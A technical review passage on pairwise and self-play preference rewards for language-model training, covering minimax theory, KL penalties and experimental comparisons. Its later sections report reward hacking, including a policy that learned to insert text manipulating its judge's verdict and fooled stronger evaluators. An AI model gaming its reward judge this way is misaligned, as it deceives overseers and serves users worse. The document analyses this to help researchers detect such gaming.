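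Each step of ordinary size lowers the product of the shares, so the loop widens, as the rising peaks in the table show. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) finds a similar drift towards extreme strategies in almost all two-player zero-sum games, although its general theorem doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors.

### What SPO's theorem guarantees

The average of the policies is much harder to beat than the last policy. The shares average 0.34, 0.31 and 0.35 over the 24 policies from the start to update 23. No opponent beats this mixture more than about 52 per cent of the time, whereas an opponent that always answers paper beats the last policy 78 per cent of the time.

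This average is close to the minimax winner, which in rock-paper-scissors gives each answer a share of 1/3. Swamy and colleagues prove that SPO's average always approaches a minimax winner. Their bound uses the regret Reg(T), which is how much more reward the best single policy in hindsight would have earned over T rounds against the same opponents. For a no-regret algorithm, Reg(T)/T shrinks towards zero. If such an algorithm trains on preferences over its own current policy, the average of its T policies is a minimax winner to within 2Reg(T)/T.

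The proof starts from the known result that if two players run no-regret algorithms against each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. One player's preference is the negative of the other's, so if both use the same algorithm and start from the same policy, they face the same learning problem and make the same update. Their policies therefore stay identical in every round, and it is enough to train a single player against itself.

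The bound holds because the policy always ties with itself, so its average score against itself is zero in every round on SPO's scale from −1 to 1. Any fixed opponent's total score against the T policies is therefore at most Reg(T). The opponent's score against the average policy equals its average score per round, so both are at most Reg(T)/T. The factor of 2 appears because the definition of an approximate equilibrium adds both players' possible gains.

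On one-step problems, Hedge with a suitable step size has an error of at most 8√(ln n/T) after T updates, where n is the number of possible answers. With three answers, about 7,000 updates guarantee that no opponent beats the average policy more than 52.5 per cent of the time. The example reached that level in 24 updates, so the bound can be very loose.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, proportional to 1/T up to a logarithmic factor, for cases with a clear winner. The winner must beat every other policy by some margin, and no two of the others may differ by more than that margin. The travel example does not meet this condition, because B beats C by far more than A beats either of them.

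Colaço Carr and colleagues extend the theory to tasks that continue indefinitely and prove convergence at a rate of 1/√K after K iterations. Their judge compares single states and actions, so the result doesn't directly cover a judge that compares whole agent trajectories.

### Is a minimax winner worth reaching?

A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is also the only minimax winner, so the two ideas differ only when no answer beats all the others. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people, each with a preference about only one pair of answers, whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups are nearly equal in size, the minimax winner gives each answer a share of about a third, and small changes in group size change the shares only slightly. A fitted reward model always ranks a single answer first, and a tiny change in group size can change which one.

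Mixing makes sense if the cycle comes from real disagreement between people. If it comes from an inconsistent judge, the minimax winner gives weight to the judge's mistakes, and the resulting variety has no particular value.

### The experiments with cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three options whose preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but with unequal margins. The minimax winner gives each option a share proportional to the margin between the other two. Over 50 million steps, SPO's average choices matched these shares almost exactly for a range of margins. A reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons always led the policy to a single option.

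They reported the average over all of training, as the theorem suggests, so this result doesn't show whether the final policy was close to the right mixture. Their second experiment shows the movement directly. A simulated four-legged robot ended each episode at some angle around its starting point, and each trajectory lost to any that ended within 45 degrees ahead of it. The preference also rewarded distance. On average, the robot covered a circle with a radius of 10, but it did this by continually moving its end point around the circle as training went on.

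The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good, but developers normally deploy the last policy or a single earlier checkpoint. Using the average would mean storing every checkpoint and picking one at random for each prompt. SPO's practical version returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data. If preferences are cyclic, the best checkpoint depends on the opponents used in validation.

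Averaging the checkpoints' weights takes fewer resources than mixing their answers, but the two methods aren't equivalent. Munos and colleagues trained two policies against a moving average of past weights. The averaged policy beat the final one 66 per cent of the time in one case and 48 per cent in the other.

### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty charges the policy for drifting from a reference policy μ. Munos and colleagues add this charge for both sides of the game:

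P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, μ) + τ × KL(π′, μ)

KL measures the distance from the reference policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game provably has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this to the shape of the penalty, which makes each side's best reply unique.

In rock-paper-scissors with equal reference shares, the penalty pulls the policy inward. If this pull outweighs the widening caused by the step size, the loop becomes a spiral that ends at the equilibrium. With η = 1, this requires τ above about 0.04 near the equilibrium. Smaller steps allow a weaker penalty.

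The drawback is that the policy settles at a different point. The table shows where it settles in the travel example when A, B and C have equal shares in both the reference policy and the fixed opponents.

| Strength of penalty, τ | Opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 1 | Fixed | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | Moving | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | Fixed | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
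| 0.01 | Moving | 0.99 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | Fixed | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |

With a strong penalty, the two kinds of opponent give nearly the same policy, which favours B. With a moving opponent, A becomes the most likely answer only when τ is below 0.36. A developer who keeps the policy close to its reference may therefore see little difference between self-play and fixed anchors.

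GRPO's division by the standard deviation σ also weakens the penalty relative to the win rates, because it scales the win rates by 1/σ but not the penalty. A penalty coefficient β therefore acts like τ = βσ. In a strictly ranked group of eight, where σ is 0.33, a coefficient of 0.05 is equivalent to a τ of 0.016.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Even with the penalty, the usual theory for Hedge-like updates covers only the average of the policies over training. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, gets a guarantee for the last policy by training against a mixture of the current policy and the reference, formed by averaging their log-probabilities. After T steps, the policy's KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps.

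In their summarisation test, a version for neural networks with a weight of 0.125 on the reference beat the self-play policy 59 per cent of the time. They didn't tune the methods separately, and they warn against treating the test as a ranking of the methods.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study an "optimistic" version of Hedge that looks one step ahead. It makes a provisional update against the previous provisional policy, then makes the real update against the new provisional one. They prove that if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability, the last policy converges to an equilibrium without a KL penalty, eventually at an exponential rate. It did so on random games with ten answers, whereas methods with a penalty stopped at a distance from equilibrium that depended on the penalty's strength.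 They lacked the resources to test it on a large language model.

Later work partly closes the gap between theory and practice. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives guarantees for the last policy when policies have shared parameters, a setup closer to a neural network than one with a separate probability for each answer. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the last policy converges quickly, but its update needs a carefully chosen step size and an extra penalty for moving away from the current policy, which makes sampling difficult.

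### What brackets and small groups break

SPO's theorem assumes that an answer's expected reward is its average preference over the current policy. A round-robin meets this assumption, but a knockout doesn't, because later opponents have already won a match. Consider a randomly drawn bracket of four with one point per win. The winner of a match between two rollouts is answer x with probability

q(x) = 2 × π(x) × B(x)

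An answer's expected points are therefore B(y) × (1 + B_q(y)), where B_q(y) is its chance of beating an opponent drawn from q. Weak answers like C are rarer in q than in the policy, so in the travel example A overtakes B slightly earlier, when C's share falls below about 0.22 instead of 0.20. This assumes that A and B are equally common at that point.

In rock-paper-scissors, this change stops the circling. The distribution q favours answers that are currently winning, so it resembles the policy a step later, and the second round works much like the look-ahead in the optimistic method. With small enough steps, the product of the three shares keeps rising and the policy spirals in to equal shares. At shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the logarithm of the product rises at a rate of 0.03, while under a round-robin it doesn't change. So a design outside the theorem can behave better than one inside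 it. However, this calculation covers only one bracket and one kind of cycle, and it leaves out seeding, noise and the division by the standard deviation.

Small groups don't change the expected update of a round-robin, but they make each update noisier. The basic theorem assumes that the learner sees the exact Borda score of every answer in every round. Swamy and colleagues also prove a version with one comparison per round, but its learner divides each result by the probability of having sampled that answer and occasionally tries answers at random, and GRPO does neither.

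An answer missing from the group gets no direct update, however good it would be. At update 19 of the rock-paper-scissors example, paper has a share of 0.09, so nearly half of all groups of eight would contain no paper, just as it is about to become the best reply. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that players who learn from sampled play spend almost all their time near strategies that almost never use at least one option, even if the equilibrium uses all of them. Its players are separate learners, so the proof doesn't directly apply to a policy playing against itself, but such a policy risks the same loss of variety.

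Real training may also be too short for the policy to complete a loop. A single loop took over 20 large updates on one prompt, while a language model may see each prompt only a few times. Cycles are more likely in features shared by many prompts, such as length or tone, because updates on every prompt then push the policy around the same loop.

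## Do these rewards train better models than pointwise scores, and are they harder to game?

Four studies trained the same starting model with pointwise and with pairwise rewards, then tested the resulting models. The table shows their main scores. Each task has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Policy | Training judge | Evaluator | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
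| Images | FLUX.1-dev | UnifiedReward (pointwise) or UnifiedReward-Think (pairwise) | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.62 | 69.46 |
| Travel planning | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.4 (GRPO), 17.2 (GSPO) | 41.8 |
| Research reports, step 600 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 42.79 (GRPO), 40.61 (GDPO) | 46.25 |
| Research reports, step 1,100 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 41.20 (GRPO), 50.71 (GDPO) | 50.57 |
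| Mathematics, science and code | Ministral-3-8B | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Known answers and tests | 51.3 | 53.5 |

GSPO and GDPO are variants of GRPO. Pairwise rewards led in four of the five rows, by between 2 and 25 points. In most cases, though, the two runs also differed in ways other than whether the judge compared answers or scored them.

### Images: a different judge

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images each. Pointwise training raised its UniGenBench score from 61.30 to 63.62, and pairwise training raised it to 69.46. Most of this difference came with the switch from UnifiedReward to UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before judging, rather than from the use of win rates. A run in which UnifiedReward-Think scored each image separately would have shown whether the comparisons or the reasoning helped.

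The largest gains were in text rendering, where the score rose from 34.44 to 47.13, and logical reasoning, where it rose from 32.05 to 44.09. A reasoning judge might well help in both areas. The scores for style and world knowledge were already close to 90 and rose by only 2.30 and 0.63 points, respectively.

The evaluation looks sound. Judgements by Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was not used for the training rewards, matched the majority of five human annotators on 83 per cent of 400 sample checks. The untrained model scored 61.30 in one table and 60.97 in another, so noise in the evaluation is probably much smaller than the pairwise lead. However, the same program generated the training prompts and the benchmark prompts. On two outside benchmarks the pairwise lead was smaller, at 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench.

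The extra judging took little time here. In a separate timing test with eight images per prompt, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step with win rates and 3 seconds with scores.

### Travel planning: a baseline that didn't learn

Zhang and colleagues report the largest gap. After fine-tuning on example trajectories, Qwen3-8B scored 16.4 on Open-Travel. ArenaRL, with 16 rollouts per query, raised the score to 41.8, while GRPO with pointwise scores left it at 16.4 and GSPO reached 17.2.

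A baseline that learns nothing suggests a problem with its reward, but pointwise scoring may not have been the cause. The pointwise judge read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. The evaluators assessed the whole trajectory, so ArenaRL's reward covered part of the test that the baselines' reward left out. A pointwise judge that read whole trajectories would have been a fairer baseline.

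Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators, so the policy may have learned preferences specific to that judge. This is unlikely to explain the whole 25.4-point gap between the ArenaRL and GRPO policies, because the reported score is the average of the two evaluators. If Claude 4 Sonnet had given both policies the same win rate, Qwen3-Max's win rates for them would have had to differ by 50.8 points. Separate scores from each evaluator would show how much of the gain depends on Qwen3-Max.

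The paper also reports that the model evaluators agreed with human evaluations 73.9 per cent of the time. That supports the evaluators in general, but it isn't a direct human comparison of ArenaRL's answers with GRPO's.

On research tasks, ArenaRL won 64.3 per cent of its comparisons with the reference answers and GRPO won 25.2 per cent, but these figures cover only the queries on which each model produced a valid answer. ArenaRL did so on 99 per cent of queries, the starting model on 32 per cent and GRPO on 17 per cent. The paper attributes the starting model's failures mainly to trajectories that overran the context window. If a missing answer counts as a loss, the win rates are roughly 64 per cent for ArenaRL, 5 per cent for the starting model and 4 per cent for GRPO.

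Much of ArenaRL's advantage on these tasks therefore came from learning to finish its answers. A simple penalty for unfinished answers might have taught the baselines to do the same. Oddly, GRPO made the problem worse, even though any reasonable judge should give a missing answer a very low score. This suggests that something besides bunched scores went wrong in the pointwise runs.

The writing experiments are better evidence because they involve no tool calls, so it matters less that the two judges read different material. Averaged over three writing benchmarks, the starting model scored 72.17, GRPO 73.60, GSPO 73.03 and ArenaRL 80.30. The evaluator scored each text separately, so the benchmark format did not favour a policy trained on comparisons. On open-ended questions from one of the benchmarks, however, ArenaRL scored about the same as GRPO (79.11 against 79.09) and lower than GSPO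 (80.06).

### Research reports: an early lead that disappeared

Yang and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison, using the same policy, training data, judge and number of rollouts in every run. The judge gives each report one number in the "overall score" versions, and scores each item of a prompt-specific checklist separately in the "rubric scores" versions. The unseen judge, Qwen3-30B, was not used to train these policies.

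| Training reward | Step 600 | Step 1,100 | Step 600, unseen judge | HealthBench-Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.13 | – | 14.12 | 47.26 |
| Dr. GRPO, overall score | 35.95 | 37.38 | 28.13 | 49.98 |
| Dr. GRPO, rubric scores | 36.97 | 37.51 | 30.02 | 49.31 |
| GRPO, overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 | 30.45 | 50.39 |
| GRPO, rubric scores | 42.79 | 41.20 | 24.22 | 50.55 |
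| GDPO, rubric scores | 40.61 | 50.71 | 33.53 | 48.21 |
| Round-robin win rates | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 | 51.69 |

At step 600, the policy trained on win rates led GDPO by 5.64 points and the best pointwise method by 3.46. By step 1,100, GDPO had caught up. With the unseen judge, the win-rate policy also ranked first at step 600, but it led GDPO by only 1.97 points. Each policy was trained only once, and the tournament runs in the same study varied by several points without a clear pattern, so leads of two or three points are weak evidence.

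GRPO with rubric scores was the best pointwise method at step 600 according to the judge used to train it, but the worst of the trained policies according to the unseen judge. The policy may have learned to produce responses that the first judge rated highly but the second did not.

The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points for tournaments compares the best of ten tournament settings with the round-robin at step 1,100. GDPO, the strongest pointwise method, scored slightly above the round-robin and 4.38 points below the best tournament setting. The ten tournament runs averaged 51.8, about one point above GDPO. Tournaments also beat GRPO in experiments with a smaller policy and with a different training judge, but neither experiment included GDPO.

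The format reward may explain part of the early lead. Every method rewards rollouts for using the required format, and GRPO adds this reward to the quality reward before dividing by the standard deviation. If one rollout in a group of eight fails the format check, and format is unrelated to quality, the format reward has a standard deviation of 0.33. When the pointwise scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a rollout one standard deviation better in quality gains about 0.15 in advantage. With strictly ranked win rates, which have a standard deviation of 0.33, it gains about 0.70.

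Win rates can therefore give quality more weight in training simply because they are more spread out. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this benefit here, as it would if quality were the only reward. GDPO was designed to keep differences in spread from changing the rewards' weight, by normalising each reward separately before combining them. That may be why it eventually matched the round-robin, although it doesn't explain why GDPO trailed GRPO with rubric scores at step 600.

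Pairwise judging sometimes took fewer judge calls than pointwise scoring. The rubrics had five to seven items, so scoring eight reports item by item took 40 to 56 calls per prompt, while the round-robin took 28. But each pairwise call is longer because the judge has to read two reports.

### Mathematics: most of the gain came from having a judge

The results in *Reasoning Arena* are the hardest to attribute to a lenient evaluator, because most of the benchmarks check answers against known solutions. The policy, Ministral-3-8B, trained for 1,500 steps with eight rollouts per problem. The baseline learned only from a program that marked solutions right or wrong. The combined methods also used a judge when all the solutions in a group received the same mark.

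| Source of reward | Average score on six benchmarks | Rollouts generated per step |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 46.3 | 908 |
| Pointwise judge only | 47.3 | 712 |
| Round-robin judge only | 51.6 | 465 |
| Program, then pointwise judge | 51.3 | 660 |
| Program, then round-robin | 53.5 | 459 |
| Program, then comparisons with selected opponents | 53.9 | 455 |

The combined pairwise methods beat the program alone by 7.2 and 7.6 points. But a pointwise judge in the same role gained 5.0 points, so about 70 per cent of the round-robin's improvement came from having any judge score the leftover groups. Comparing the solutions added the other 2.2 points. The round-robin beat the pointwise judge on all six benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Three of the six are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, so the differences on individual benchmarks are uncertain.

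The pointwise judge's scale was also poorly suited to the task. The judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, and its instructions reserved 0 for solutions that were incorrect or had fatal errors. Because it was shown the correct answer, a judge that followed the instructions would give 0 to every solution in a group where all the answers were wrong, and usually 1 where all were right. Its purpose was to distinguish between solutions within those groups. The pairwise judge had to say which of two solutions was better or declare a tie.

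The rollout counts support this explanation. The training program discards a group if all its rewards are equal and generates another to fill the batch. It generated 660 rollouts per step with the pointwise judge and 459 with the round-robin. If the round-robin left almost no groups to discard, then well over half of the groups sent to the pointwise judge still ended with equal scores. Giving the pointwise judge a scale with more levels and instructions to grade partial progress might have closed some of the 2.2-point gap.

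### Offline tests point both ways

Testing judges without training a model can separate the judge's effect from other differences between training runs. When Landesberg had judges choose the best of four answers, comparing every pair in a round-robin did worse than pointwise scoring with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

But another analysis in the same paper favours pairwise verdicts. For 3,741 prompts with four candidate answers each, it ranked the answers by the pairwise verdicts available. This captured 51.3 per cent of the possible gain over a random choice, against 20.7 per cent for pointwise scores. It also reduced the share of tied pairs from 65 to 41 per cent. Almost none of the prompts had verdicts for all six pairs, however, and the paper treats the result as exploratory.

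Pointwise scores tied so often in this analysis that they left a lot for comparisons to add. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* also found pairwise comparison more accurate than pointwise scoring, except on near ties, which are common among rollouts from a single policy.

None of these tests shows what happens when a policy trains against the judge, and Liu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to this. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as a reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its score without reasoning first agreed with the reference slightly more (87.8 out of 100) than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason first (85.9). Yet the reference judge rated the policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge poorly and those trained with the 4-billion-parameter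 judge highly. The next experiments show that even the high rating was misleading.

### Do pairwise rewards prevent gaming?

A policy games its judge, or "hacks" its reward, when it earns higher rewards without producing better answers. Wang and colleagues present win rates as a way to reduce such gaming. When they trained a model on scores from HPSv2, a pointwise reward model, its pictures became severely over-saturated from about step 160 while the reward kept rising. Its UniGenBench score also fell, from 61.30 before training to 58.77. The pictures from pairwise training kept the original style.

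The paper's measures of image quality don't detect the problem, however.

| Training reward | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise win rates | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The HPSv2 and UnifiedReward policies score higher than the untrained model on all four measures, even though the paper says their pictures became over-saturated or unnaturally dark. Either the measures don't detect these faults, or the scores come from checkpoints where the faults were still mild. In both cases, the higher scores for pairwise training can't show that it avoided such faults. The evidence that it did is a set of example pictures, which are persuasive for these reward models, but blind human ratings of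 many pictures would be much stronger evidence.

The UnifiedReward scores also fit poorly with the paper's explanation. The policy trained to maximise UnifiedReward scored lower on it than the policy trained on win rates. If the first policy's main fault had been over-optimising UnifiedReward, it should have scored higher.

### Policies that fooled a pairwise judge

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a pairwise reward does not prevent gaming. They trained two pairwise judges from Qwen3-8B to imitate the reference judge. The judge that gave its verdict immediately matched the reference on 90.0 per cent of test pairs, and the one that reasoned first matched it on 94.8 per cent. Each judge then compared every pair of answers in groups of eight from Llama-3.1-8B, and each answer's win rate was its reward.

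The policy trained by the first judge showed severe reward hacking, and the reference judge disagreed with the training judge about its progress. The policy trained by the reasoning judge seemed to do far better. The reference judge rated it highly, and so did GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard-V2, where the policy scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts. These scores were close to those of OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model.

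When the researchers read the answers, they found that the second policy had exploited its judge too. It had learned to write text that influenced the verdict instead of helping the user. The same tactic worked on the reference judge and on GPT-4.1, so testing with a different and more capable model had not exposed the problem.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning pointwise judge ended up severely reward hacking. Larger judges delayed this, but neither a KL penalty nor a detailed rubric prevented it. Llama-3.1-8B also learned to manipulate pointwise judges that reasoned, much as it did under pairwise training.

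The pairwise version transferred better to Arena-Hard-V2. A policy trained with a reasoning pointwise judge scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing but only 39.1 per cent on hard prompts, where the pairwise policy scored 86.2. One reason may be that the benchmark also compares answers in pairs, so the pairwise policy was trained on the same kind of judgment. The pairwise judge was also larger, with 8 billion parameters rather than 4 billion, so the format may not be the only cause.

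These results don't contradict the cleaner results reported by Wang and colleagues, because the tasks and judges were different and gaming can take a long time to appear. In the pointwise runs with reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then climbed quickly. The researchers think the policies discovered their strategy at that point, so a run that stopped at step 600 might have looked harmless.

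### Why a shared bias survives aggregation

When Wang and colleagues reversed 10 per cent of verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell by only 1.54 points. Liu and colleagues trained a non-reasoning pairwise judge that also disagreed with its reference on 10 per cent of test pairs, but the policy trained with that judge gamed it severely. A policy can exploit consistent errors, unlike random ones, by learning to produce a feature that the judge overrates.

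Suppose some of the policy's answers contain a trick, and the judge prefers an answer with the trick to one without it with probability q. Between two answers of the same kind, it picks at random. If a share p of the policy's answers contain the trick, the expected win rates are

with the trick: p/2 + (1 − p) × q

without the trick: p × (1 − q) + (1 − p)/2

The difference is q − 1/2, whatever the value of p. If q is 0.9, using the trick raises an answer's win rate by 0.4, whether few answers use it or nearly all do. This gap remains until every answer uses the trick.

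More comparisons reduce only the random scatter around this difference, so a larger group makes the judge's bias easier for the policy to learn.

The same applies to the other ways of combining verdicts, because they receive only the verdicts and can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a real difference in quality. In a knockout, answers with the trick tend to advance, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives them higher strengths. Showing each pair in both orders removes position bias, but the judge still prefers the answer with the trick in both orders.

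Win rates cap the size of the advantage, which may make the policy change more slowly. But the policy still moves towards whatever the judge prefers, and a long enough run may end with the same behaviour as one without the cap.

### What a flat training curve conceals

In pointwise training, a very high average reward can at least warn developers that a policy may be gaming its judge. Most policies that Liu and colleagues trained with non-reasoning pointwise judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. A developer who sees a small model earn near-perfect scores on every prompt has a reason to inspect its answers.

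Win rates give no such warning, because their average within a group is always 1/2, whether the model's answers improve, get worse or become better at fooling the judge. Yang and colleagues say their tournament rewards can't show whether training has converged. They use the reward curve only to check that the program is computing rewards normally, and measure progress on separate benchmarks.

A made-up example shows what a developer would see. At the start, 1 per cent of the policy's answers contain a trick. The training judge prefers an answer with the trick to one without it 90 per cent of the time. The trick makes answers worse, so an unbiased judge prefers the answer without it 70 per cent of the time. Each update follows the Hedge rule with a step size of 1. The last two columns compare the policy with a fixed set of answers that are as good as its own answers without the trick.

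| Updates | Answers with the trick | Average reward in training | Wins against fixed answers, training judge | Wins against fixed answers, unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.50 | 53% | 49% |
| 10 | 36% | 0.50 | 64% | 43% |
| 15 | 80% | 0.50 | 82% | 34% |
| 20 | 97% | 0.50 | 89% | 31% |

The average reward doesn't change, even though the trick spreads to almost every answer. Comparing the policy with a fixed outside baseline reveals a change, but if the training judge makes that comparison, the change looks like excellent progress. The decline appears only when a judge without the same bias compares the same answers.

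This is why Liu and colleagues compared their pairwise policies with fixed GPT-4o answers and used two judges, the training judge and a reference judge. When the training judge didn't reason, the two judges disagreed, which revealed the gaming. When the training judge did reason, both judges gave the policy high marks because the same manipulation worked on both. People discovered what the policy had learned only by reading its answers.
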